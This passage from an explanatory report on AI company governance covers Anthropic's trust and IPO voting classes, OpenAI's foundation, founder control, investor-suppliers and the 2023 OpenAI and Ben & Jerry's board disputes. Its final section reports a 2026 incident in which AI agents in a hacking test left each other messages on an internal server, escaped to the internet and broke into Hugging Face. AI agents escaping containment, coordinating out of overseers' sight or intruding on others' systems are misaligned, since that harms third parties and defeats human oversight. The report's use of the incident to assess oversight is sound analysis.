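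The trust can replace directors, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions. Both can be true if the trust acts through its directors. The earlier charter required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This warning would have given the trust's directors time to object.

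### Whether shareholders can still end the trust

Anthropic originally let a supermajority of stockholders amend the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The required supermajority was to rise over time, so overruling the trustees would become harder as the technology grew more powerful. A paper discussed in Fortune (June 2026) still described a supermajority of investors as able to terminate the arrangement.

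It is uncertain whether that power survived the flotation. The charter in force in early October gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several share classes. The author, loops, presumed that any power to dissolve the trust was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

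The IPO seems to have given insiders more of this power. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic planned to let employees cast tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

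If that reading is right, the trustees are easier to overrule than their right to elect four directors suggests, but outside investors can no longer do it. Employees may be the first to object to a dangerous product because they see it before anyone else. But many also own shares, which could make them a source of amoral drift.

The outcome of a vote to end the trust would also depend on how the supermajority is counted. If it were counted in general votes, public shareholders could not win without the founders, since Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of those votes. If it were counted by financial stake, the largest business partners would have the most influence. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, so together they could block any proposal that needed more than 72%.

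### What Anthropic's public shareholders can decide

Public shareholders cannot win a general vote when the founders agree among themselves. According to the filing, they generally cannot affect the result "regardless of how they vote". Their votes matter if the founders are deadlocked, because the Class F votes then follow them. Public shareholders also keep the separate class vote that Delaware law requires for some charter amendments.

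Outside investors had a little more formal power before the company went public. Holders of voting preferred shares, which investors receive in private funding rounds, elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. The general vote now fills all three seats that do not belong to the trust, so the founders can choose all three directors. An investor may still win a seat by persuading the founders or the trust, but cannot outvote them.

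A takeover would not help either, because someone who bought every Anthropic share with a claim on profits would still have only 49.9% of the general vote. This protects the company from the kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales described, but it also prevents a rescue by a buyer who thinks the founders and the trustees are making a terrible mistake.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives its directors another reason to refuse a bid. They may weigh the price against concerns about how the buyer would run the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), law professor Stavros Gadinis contrasts this with Twitter. In his view, Elon Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he would manage the platform badly.

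Shareholders must together own $2 million worth of shares to sue directors for neglecting the public purpose. That was about 22,500 shares at Anthropic's closing price on November 20. Many funds can easily afford that, but few such suits are likely to succeed.

The founders' control could eventually end, but public shareholders would not then control the board. Under the terms KSL describes, directors would begin serving staggered three-year terms. The trust's special share has no expiry date. As long as the trust kept its rights, shareholders who opposed the board could win at most three of the seven seats, and winning them might take up to three years.

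### OpenAI and its foundation

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a simpler structure. In October 2025 it turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove every director, as an agreement with California's attorney general confirms. Other investors own most of the company but cannot vote out its board.

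The OpenAI Foundation's position resembles that of the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has a similar stake in its company and replaced most of the company's board in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation also has a large financial interest, unlike Anthropic's trust. If OpenAI lost $100 billion of value, the Foundation would lose $26 billion that it could have given away. Its directors would not lose that money themselves, but many would find the loss hard to ignore.

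The harder problem is that many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If that board makes a serious mistake, they will have to judge their own decision, and dismissing the board would mean dismissing themselves. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the agreement is stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she says that for directors who serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

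OpenAI has kept some of the Foundation's directors off the company's board. One is Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. Another is Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and may observe the company's board meetings but not vote. An observer can learn about a problem directly, much as Novo Nordisk's future chair did in 2025, without having to defend the board's decisions later.

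The committee belongs to the nonprofit and can order changes to safety procedures. It can also halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This power is unusually direct, because an ordinary owner who wanted to stop a product would have to persuade the directors or replace them, while the committee can stop a single release without replacing the board.

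Under OpenAI's procedures, though, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee does not have to approve a model in advance, so it has to learn of a danger and choose to step in. At Anthropic, it is less clear who would make the final decision on a dangerous model. Its board has a safety and risk committee, but Frazier saw no explicit rule in the prospectus that managers must defer to the board on such a decision.

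The Foundation's powers could also change. Many people expect OpenAI to list its shares, and one critic told Fortune that if the company's structure lowered the share price, it might ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. Public shareholders might prefer a company whose directors they could elect. OpenAI's board crisis of 2023 made it urgent to settle a separate question, whether the Foundation should outrank those investors.

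### Founders who control larger companies

At Meta, which develops its own AI models, Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. He is also chief executive and chairs the board. Other shareholders cannot outvote him, so an independent director who opposes him keeps her seat only as long as he allows it. Among listed AI developers, Meta is the clearest case of a company whose controlling owner would have to correct his own decisions.

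Alphabet, which owns Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, separates ownership from management a little more. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the shares that carry ten votes each, which has long given them a narrow majority of the votes together. They gave up their management posts in 2019 but stayed on the board, and a hired chief executive, Sundar Pichai, runs the company. Alphabet thus resembles the large American companies whose founder had stepped back and hired a chief executive.

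Page and Brin could dismiss Pichai through the board if they thought Google was taking too much risk with AI. But neither has a majority of the votes alone, and Brin has returned to work on Google's models, so he is less separate from management than his formal role suggests. Alphabet can also pay staff in non-voting shares without weakening the founders' control.

SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns the AI developer xAI, has two classes of shares that give its founder and chief executive, Elon Musk, significant voting power. Filings with the US communications regulator showed that he held a large majority of the votes well before the merger with xAI. He therefore has much the same power as Zuckerberg, but because SpaceX also launches satellites and astronauts, investors who trust him with rockets but not with AI cannot vote on the two separately.

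Microsoft is the exception, with one class of shares, one vote per share and no controlling shareholder. Its largest holders are firms that manage index funds and other investments for millions of people. In principle, these investors could replace the board, but each has a reason to leave the work and cost to the others.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is privately owned, and outsiders know much less about it. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he also co-founded. Company records that journalists examined in early 2025 showed that Liang held a large majority of DeepSeek. It had grown without the venture investors who usually ask for board seats and regular reports. Liang could resist pressure for quick profits more easily than most founders, but he had no large outside investor to question his judgement. The Chinese state can influence any company on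 its territory, and that influence may matter more than the formal votes.

### Investors that are also suppliers

Some of the largest investors in AI developers also sell them chips and computing power. When Anthropic listed, Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and the investment arm of the chip maker TSMC bought $26 billion of its shares in a private sale. Zinner reports that five of the seven already sold chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. Their new shares are all Class N, which carry no general votes. Amazon did not take part in the sale, but it also supplies computing power to Anthropic and owns a larger stake than any of the seven.

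A shareholder that is also a supplier may have different interests from other shareholders. Suppose a company owns 10% of an AI developer and also sells it chips, keeping 40 cents of each dollar of sales as profit. The developer is considering a delay that would prevent a $20 billion loss in its value but cancel $10 billion of chip orders. The delay would save the supplier $2 billion as a shareholder but cost it $4 billion in chip profits, so it would oppose a delay that the other shareholders should welcome.

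The suppliers' contracts give them some influence that their shares do not. The contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. AMD, for example, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares in Anthropic as the company took delivery of AMD's chips and put them to use. AMD paid the first $2.5 billion when the shares were listed, and the rest still depends on such milestones. These terms reward Anthropic for expanding. Zinner cautions that no supplier is known to have used its contract to pressure the company.

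For now, Anthropic does not depend heavily on any one investor for cash. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the flotation, while about $70.7 billion of its commitments fell due in the year after September 2026. Its commitments total roughly $900 billion over a much longer period, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. If sales grow too slowly to cover them, Anthropic will have to raise more money, and its suppliers will be among the obvious sources. Investors without votes could then ask for conditions.

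Several of these companies have also invested in competing developers. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI as well as its new shares in Anthropic, and Nvidia has invested in both. An investor with stakes in two rivals gains less when one overtakes the other, so in theory it should worry more about a reckless race between them. Pension funds with similarly wide holdings have not always behaved that way, and Nvidia profits from selling chips to every competitor. Google sells models that compete with Anthropic's, which gives it a different reason to want Anthropic to progress more slowly.

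### What outside shareholders have asked for

Investors in a listed US company who cannot elect a director can still raise an issue publicly by putting a proposal on the ballot at the annual meeting, if they have held a fairly small stake for long enough. Most proposals are requests, such as for a report, and the board can ignore them even if they win a majority.

In 2022 shareholders asked Amazon to report on how customers used its facial recognition software. After ChatGPT appeared that November, shareholders began asking about newer kinds of AI. The investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta to report on the risk that their models would spread false information. The AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, asked Apple and Netflix to disclose how they used AI and what ethical rules they followed. In 2024 Microsoft's shareholders also voted on proposals about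 the use of its AI in oil and gas production and the sources of its training data.

None of these proposals passed. The AFL-CIO's came closest, at two companies without a controlling shareholder. Where a founder has most of the votes, the published result hides how other investors voted. If the founder opposes a proposal, a simple correction is

support among other shareholders = reported support ÷ (1 − founder's share of the votes cast)

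If a proposal at Meta wins 20% of the vote and Zuckerberg, with 60%, opposes it, then half of the other votes supported it. The same 20% at Microsoft would mean that a fifth of investors agreed. Outside support at Meta could be even higher than half, because Zuckerberg always votes and many small shareholders do not. If the others cast only four-fifths of their votes, Zuckerberg would have about 65% of the total cast, and 20% overall would mean support from about 57% of the others who voted.

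A shareholder proposal that cannot pass may still have some effect. Managers may not want to openly ignore most of their outside investors, and companies sometimes agree to publish information if shareholders withdraw a proposal. The pension funds that seem to have reduced pollution did not control any of the companies involved. But shareholders can get reports more easily than changes to a product, and a company can describe its safety procedures at length without making them stricter.

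US regulators have also made it easier for companies to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot. In November 2021, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, gave more protection to proposals on issues that matter widely to society. They reversed this in February 2025, so shareholders now have to show why an issue is significant for the particular company. That should be easier for AI risks at an AI developer than at most businesses. The company can still object that a proposal, such as a demand to delay one model, interferes too closely with its everyday decisions.

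In November 2025 the SEC's staff went further and said it would stop ruling on most requests to exclude proposals during the 2026 annual meeting season. A company could exclude a proposal based on its own reading of the rules, and shareholders who disagreed would have to sue or campaign against it. Texas, where SpaceX has its headquarters, passed a law in 2025 that lets some listed companies require shareholders to hold a much larger stake before submitting a proposal. Such a rule would most hurt small investors, who have made many of the proposals on AI.

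Anthropic's public shareholders may try this route at its first annual meeting as a listed company. The founders could defeat a proposal even if every public shareholder backed it.

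## Investors and mission guardians at OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben and Jerry's

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit and the trustees of Anthropic's trust are mission guardians, people who may put a company's purpose ahead of its investors' returns. If owners are the last check on a failing board, investors should be able to remove guardians who make a serious mistake, but that power could defeat the guardians' purpose if they are there to protect the public from investors. In November 2023, OpenAI's investors helped reverse the guardians' decision to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. People still disagree about whether the investors rescued the company or disabled its main safeguard.

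### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it moved its staff and business into a for-profit subsidiary in which investors could buy a share of the profits. Microsoft eventually owned 49% of the subsidiary and committed up to $13 billion. Venture capital funds and OpenAI employees also held stakes. None of these owners could vote for the nonprofit's directors, who controlled the subsidiary and chose their own successors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, conclude that these directors apparently had no duty except to the nonprofit's mission of building advanced AI that is safe and benefits everyone. OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

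Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: chief executSam Altman, chair Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation. Any four members could dismiss the chief executive.

At noon on Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders told Altman on a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and as a director. In a public statement, they said he had not been consistently candid with them. They gave Microsoft only a few minutes' notice. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft said publicly that it looked forward to working with the new leaders.

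By Saturday Microsoft was privately pressing the board to bring Altman back. Thrive Capital and other investors also campaigned for his return, while OpenAI's senior managers negotiated with the directors. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told them that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Few directors of an ordinary company could defend that position, but a nonprofit whose only purpose was safe and beneficial AI might in principle be right to close a dangerous business.

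On Sunday the directors refused to give way. They replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there.

On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

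Talks continued on Tuesday, and on Wednesday, November 22, the board gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

The investors had no votes, so they relied on what they could offer or withhold. Microsoft supplied most of OpenAI's computing power, and its offer to Altman gave the staff somewhere to go. Employees also had money at stake. Thrive had been preparing to buy shares from them, so many expected to turn their stakes into cash soon. Suppose an engineer held $2 million of shares. She could lose nearly all of it if OpenAI fell apart, but would keep it if the directors resigned. With a job waiting at Microsoft, she risked little by signing the letter. She may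 also have admired Altman or thought the directors reckless, and nobody can tell from her signature which reason mattered most.

Investors at OpenAI used the same kind of pressure to restore a founder that Uber's investors had used to remove one in 2017. Both groups prevailed over people they could not outvote.

### Why the directors dismissed Altman

The investors defeated a safety check only if the directors had acted to make OpenAI safer. Safety was apparently part of the reason, according to Fried and Reiter, who cite press reports that some directors thought Altman was rushing products to market and telling the board too little. The directors learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Altman had also clashed with Toner over one of her research papers, which criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Fried and Reiter allow that the directors may have had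 other motives, including simple dislike of Altman.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board and gave a different explanation. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not over concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work. WilmerHale found that the old board had the authority to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it. OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the board that commissioned it owed its position to the deal that brought Altman back.

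The two explanations can be reconciled, because part-time directors who think the chief executive is misleading them cannot judge whether the next model will be safe, even if they have no complaint about the current one. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* quotes Toner as saying soon afterwards that the aim was to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that former directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them. The testimony was part of a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, brought and lost.

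Still, a general loss of trust is a weaker reason to endanger a company than a specific hazard, and it is harder to explain to 770 employees. The board's public statement gave no example of what Altman had concealed.

### How Ben & Jerry's directors fought Unilever

Fried and Reiter compare OpenAI's crisis with a much longer one at Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company that Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded in Vermont in 1978. After the company went public in 1984, the founders kept control through shares with extra votes. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak. The consumer goods company Unilever bought the business in 2000.

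To win the deal, Unilever accepted an unusual board on which it could fill two of the eleven seats, one of them with the chief executive it appointed. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could ask for one of them to be removed. Unilever controlled finance and operations, while the board looked after the company's social mission and could block uses of the brand that it reasonably judged harmful to the brand's integrity.

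For two decades Unilever and Ben & Jerry's independent directors kept their disputes private. In July 2021 the directors, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who had sold its ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. The directors objected to sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Fried and Reiter explain that Israeli law stopped Zinger from refusing to sell there while he sold in Israel, so in practice the company could leave the West Bank only by leaving Israel. Ben & Jerry's chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a sentence to the announcement promising to stay in Israel in some other way. The directors told NBC that this was not their position.

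Several US states with laws against boycotts of Israel told their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities. Zinger sued, and US senators called for an investigation. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving Zinger the rights to run the business in Israel and the West Bank under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. Zinger, whose licence had been due to expire at the end of that year, now owned the local business and could sell the ice cream indefinitely.

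Ben and Jerry's directors sued Unilever, settled, and sued again in 2024, accusing it of censoring their statements about Gaza. Unilever denied this. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, so the directors' later actions would no longer affect Unilever's shareholders.

### The case for letting investors remove guardians

Fried and Reiter begin with incentives. Like the nonprofit directors Karnofsky describes, guardians who choose their own successors have a goal that is hard to measure, and no outsider can dismiss them. A company therefore can't reward them for success or punish them for failure. Most critics conclude that guardians will do too little because founders, investors and staff will wear them down. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may also do too much, harming both investors and their own cause, which the pair call "double trouble".

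In Fried and Reiter's account, both boards undermined their own aims. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end sales in the West Bank but ended up making them permanent. OpenAI's directors wanted a safer company, but Altman stayed, most of the directors lost their seats, and researchers known for caring about safety later left to start competitors. Fried and Reiter suggest that guardians may misjudge how much power they have, or may care more about taking a stand than about succeeding. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors whom investors could replace would have caused either crisis.

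Fried and Reiter's remedy is a "kill switch", a rule that lets a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians. Anthropic's trust began with one, though outside investors may have lost that power when the company went public. Fried and Reiter expect that guardians who fear dismissal will usually back down before investors need to vote. They also think investors would not dismiss the guardians if humanity were really in danger, partly for fear of public criticism or government intervention.

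The guardians' protection from dismissal depends heavily on the size of the majority required. Suppose they block a product that would earn investors $50 billion and cause an expected $100 billion of harm to other people. By Hart and Zingales's formula, a shareholder would side with the guardians if she gave other people's losses at least half the weight of her own. Such shareholders would need to hold half the votes to save the guardians if a simple majority could dismiss them, but just over 20% if dismissal required 80% of the votes.

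But this protection works only if shareholders believe the guardians' estimate of the harm. Even a shareholder who cared about strangers as much as herself would vote to dismiss the guardians if she thought the expected harm was $10 billion, because the product would seem to do more good than damage. Managers will often have seen a danger that is obvious to investors, so guardians are most useful when they understand a danger that investors doubt. Investors are also most likely to remove them in that situation.

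Fried and Reiter accept part of this objection. They say a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little, and they do not claim to know whether OpenAI's arrangement is good for society. Their case is strongest as advice to investors.

### How much three companies can prove

Fried and Reiter looked for companies that combine outside investors with guardians whose mission can conflict sharply with profit, and found only three.

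| Company | What the guardians controlled | Could investors dismiss them? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's | Social mission and brand | Not under the original terms | Sales in Israel and the West Bank continued under a new owner |
| OpenAI in 2023 | The whole business | No | Altman returned and most of the directors left |
| Anthropic before its flotation | A majority of board seats | Yes, with a large enough majority | No public crisis of this kind by May 2026, when Fried and Reiter wrote |

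The three cases leave out Patagonia, Bosch and Mozilla, where purpose-driven bodies control businesses that have no comparable outside investors. They also leave out Novo Nordisk and the chocolate maker Hershey. Foundations or trusts control those companies, but they need dividends to pay for research or a school, so their aims rarely conflict with those of other shareholders. These choices are reasonable, but three cases cannot establish how often guardians fail. If each such company had a one-in-four chance of a serious crisis, exactly two out of three would have one about 14% of the time. If the chance were nine in ten, the same result would occur about 24% of the time, so it hardly helps distinguish a moderate risk from a near certainty.

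The two crises may also be a misleading sample of what the guardians did. In 2008 Ben & Jerry's chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. By the board's account, it objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the factory open. Outsiders notice public fights much more readily than plans a company quietly drops, so judging guardians by their public fights will underrate them.

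Another problem with measuring failure partly by investors' losses is that guardians who stop a profitable but harmful product will always cost investors money, even though stopping it may be their job. Fried and Reiter agree that investors' losses alone do not make an arrangement a failure, so their verdict depends on whether the guardians also damaged the mission.

Even the investors' losses from the 2021 announcement are uncertain. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion within days, and Gioino puts the fall over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. But Unilever also reported disappointing results that week. Its shares dropped by as much as 6% on July 22, three days after the announcement, when it warned that rising commodity prices would squeeze its margins. Gioino puts the fall for the whole first week at 8%. The states' sales came to almost $1 billion, less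 than 1% of Unilever's value of about $150 billion. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, but by then he had also made a failed bid for another company's consumer business and faced an activist investor on the board.

The damage to the mission is also debatable. Fried and Reiter say the directors strayed from Ben & Jerry's historical mission, which concerned issues such as sustainability and farming, and that the company's charter required its mission to be nonpartisan. Yet the same passage of the charter refers to eliminating injustices in "local, national and international communities", which gave the directors some basis for their view. The directors also won commitments from Unilever, which promised money for human rights groups when it settled their first lawsuit and later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers.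 The directors say Unilever did not keep these promises. Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

Nobody has measured whether OpenAI became less safe. Sutskever's departure fits Fried and Reiter's account fairly well, but Murati's fits it less well because she had signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

### The opposite lesson from Ben & Jerry's

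The directors at Ben & Jerry's may have had too little power to protect its mission. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) warns that a parent company, as sole shareholder, can mistreat a subsidiary that has a social purpose if their aims differ. Unilever could transfer the Israeli business without the directors' consent. In 2025 it stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, saying that the charity's trustees, who included members of the independent board, had resisted an audit.

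Magnum then found a way to remove directors it supposedly could not dismiss. In December 2025 it changed the company's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. Magnum also required the remaining independent directors to sign its code of conduct, and they resigned instead. By early 2026 only the owner's two appointees were left on the board.

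On August 21, 2026, a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' lawsuit and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports the judge's view that the merger agreement did not let the independent directors sue on the company's behalf, including over who joins or leaves the board. They may still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments in their own names.

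Five days later Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and plans to replace its foundation. Ben Cohen called the appointments improper, while a company spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement, according to Wells-Spackman (2026) in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*. If the courts uphold Magnum's changes, the owner had a kind of kill switch after all. Fried and Reiter anticipate this objection and reply that everyone treated the directors as irremovable for more than four years, while the damage was happening. That fairly describes Unilever's position, but guardians who cannot enforce their powers in court may keep them only as long as it suits the owner.

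### When staff and suppliers want profit

Even when shareholders lose power, other people still have a reason to want profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers who also hold large stakes in a company's future profits. Hart and Zingales had worried about scattered shareholders selling to a ruthless bidder. The chapter suggests that AI founders who guarded against shareholders had been "solving for the wrong variable". Their companies depend on a small number of skilled researchers and on the computing power of a few technology giants, and many of these researchers and suppliers received equity through pay or financing deals.

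OpenAI's crisis supports this argument. The directors did not have to fear a shareholder vote or a takeover, but they could not run the company without its researchers and Microsoft's computers. A kill switch would have made little difference, because investors prevailed without one. The directors were insulated only from dismissal by vote, which weakens Fried and Reiter's description of OpenAI's guardians as fully insulated from investors.

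The theory is less good at predicting what staff will do when they disagree with one another about safety. Some researchers join AI companies because they worry about the technology, and may leave or speak out if a company becomes careless. Their shares give them a reason to stay quiet, but a company that loses its most cautious researchers may find it hard to replace them.

Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, is also sceptical of structures that put public interests ahead of profit, and argues that policymakers should support them only if they change a company's decisions and do not drive away the money and talent that responsible development needs. Guardians who care only about the public may still not change those decisions, because a supplier that controls the computing power, or a founder whom staff will follow, can make them choose between giving way and watching the company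 fail. Guardians may also lack the skill to recognise danger. Independent directors may help if a company would release a dangerous product because its managers put profit first. But a company can also release one because nobody recognised the danger, and outsiders who spend a few hours a month on the company are less likely to recognise it than the people who built the product.

OpenAI's original structure also limited the profits of investors and employees, in some cases to 100 times what they put in. This limit was very loose. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calculates that 100 times Microsoft's $13 billion would be $1.3 trillion, so the limit would have affected Microsoft only if OpenAI had become one of the world's largest companies. Weiss adds that big technology companies often invest to get early access to a technology or to gain customers for their other products, and a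 limit on dividends does not restrict those benefits.

A tighter limit on investors' returns could even discourage caution. Suppose an investor can receive at most $10 billion. If the company releases its product now, she will get the full $10 billion. If it spends two more years on safety, her stake has an equal chance of being worth $5 billion or $30 billion. Waiting is worth $17.5 billion to her on average without the limit but only $7.5 billion with it, so the limit gives her a reason to prefer the early release. OpenAI dropped its limit in 2025.

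### Whether Anthropic's trust could resist investors

Some critics of Anthropic fear that its guardians have too little power. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, argued on the website LessWrong that the trust might be powerless, because shareholders could overrule it and Anthropic had not said how many shareholders that would take. The trust's majority on the board may also give it less power than it seems to. Fried and Reiter point out that under the charter in force before the flotation, certain decisions could require the consent of either a director chosen by investors or at least 61% of the directors. The trust's four directors made up 57% of the seven-member board, so they might have been able to block such a decision but could not have approved one by themselves. Anthropic had not published the agreement that listed these decisions.

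*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* asks who would act if the trustees neglected their job. Most trusts have beneficiaries who can sue a careless trustee, but Anthropic's trust serves a purpose rather than beneficiaries. The company's lawyers have said that the company and some groups of long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust's terms. Shareholders might sue trustees who hurt the company, but they would have little reason to sue trustees who let it sell something profitable and unsafe. A kill switch held by investors has the same bias, because it protects against guardians who do too much but does not help the public when guardians do too little.

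The chapter also gives reason to doubt that trustees who serve one-year terms will become attached to their role. Research suggests that foundation-owned companies do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves almost as owners. When the chapter appeared in 2025, two of Anthropic's first five trustees had left and had not been replaced. However, Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the company's board, so they can judge its directors without judging themselves.

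These criticisms all concern what the trust could do in a conflict, and no public conflict has tested it. Trustees who have agreed with the company so far may share its judgment, have influenced the company in private, or have avoided a fight they expected to lose.

### A bad decision or a defeated check

OpenAI's investors have a good case that they corrected a serious mistake. Four directors risked the whole company without preparing its staff or its largest backer. The interim chief executive they chose joined the campaign against them, and within three days one of the four had changed his mind. If WilmerHale was right, the directors were not responding to a dangerous product. Directors of an ordinary company who behaved this way would deserve to lose their seats, and owners who stepped in within five days would be a good example of a third line of defence.

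But the people who reversed the decision did not first find out whether the directors' complaint was true. Investors were campaigning for Altman's return within a day, long before WilmerHale interviewed anyone. Shear had proposed an independent investigation when he took over as interim chief executive, and the investors could have asked the staff to wait for it. That would have been difficult while Microsoft was offering them jobs, though Microsoft could have made its offer conditional on the result.

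The investors also succeeded more because of their power over the company than because of the merits of the case. Microsoft and the staff could have applied the same pressure if the directors had dismissed Altman for hiding a dangerous model. Many employees might then have sided with the board, but only if they believed it, and those with the most to lose would have had the strongest reason to doubt the danger. The investors probably overturned a badly handled decision. But they also showed later directors that they could lose the company and their seats by dismissing Altman, and those directors will remember this even when they have better grounds. The effect on later directors may matter more to the public than the reversal of the original decision.

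### Why two former directors turned to government

After their defeat, Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that they had once hoped OpenAI could govern itself, but no longer believed that any such company could reliably resist the pressure to make a profit. They called on governments to regulate AI, while warning that badly designed rules could burden smaller companies. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two members of the new board, rejected their account of OpenAI in the same magazine, citing WilmerHale's review. Toner and McCauley have an obvious reason to blame the structure more than their own handling of the crisis, but their argument for regulation does not depend on whether they were right about Altman.

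In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware preserved the authority that OpenAI's mission guardians had been unable to defend in 2023. OpenAI had announced a plan in December 2024 that would have reduced the nonprofit to a large shareholder without control. The Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on replacing the capped-profit subsidiary. In April 2025 AI researchers and other critics, including three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general to block the change, as Weiss recounts. The next month, after talks with both offices, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The attorneys general let it remove the cap on profits, but apparently insisted on a rule that directors must consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security.

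The attorneys general could do this because OpenAI had started as a charity. They have no such power over Anthropic, whose trust is not charitable, or over companies that founders control. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general will have the resources or political strength to watch OpenAI closely for years. Protecting the guardians at one company may achieve little by itself, since a competitor without guardians can pursue whatever they reject. A law that applied to every developer would remove that competitor's advantage, and would still bind a company whose investors had dismissed its guardians.

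## Whether AI developers' owners could see a danger, want to stop it and act in time

The 2023 crisis at OpenAI, in which Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their board seats, was a dispute about trust, so it is a poor guide to how owners would deal with a model that was already doing damage. A better test came in July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) escaped from an experiment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Owners must meet five conditions to work as a last check, and the incident mainly tests two of them, information and time. Owners also need a motive to prevent such accidents, and very powerful AI might one day weaken the power they have now.

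### When OpenAI's owners could have known

The agents were taking a hacking test that OpenAI uses to measure how dangerous a model could be. OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet, and had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. The main dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

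| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents left each other messages on an internal server and got onto the internet | One internal team, which saw some of this |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert | On-call staff, who traced it to the agents and let the test continue |
| July 5–7 | Staff investigated a server crash that the agents had caused, fixed some weaknesses and resumed testing | Leaders in charge of incidents, who were unaware of the message board |
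| July 10–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, by its account |
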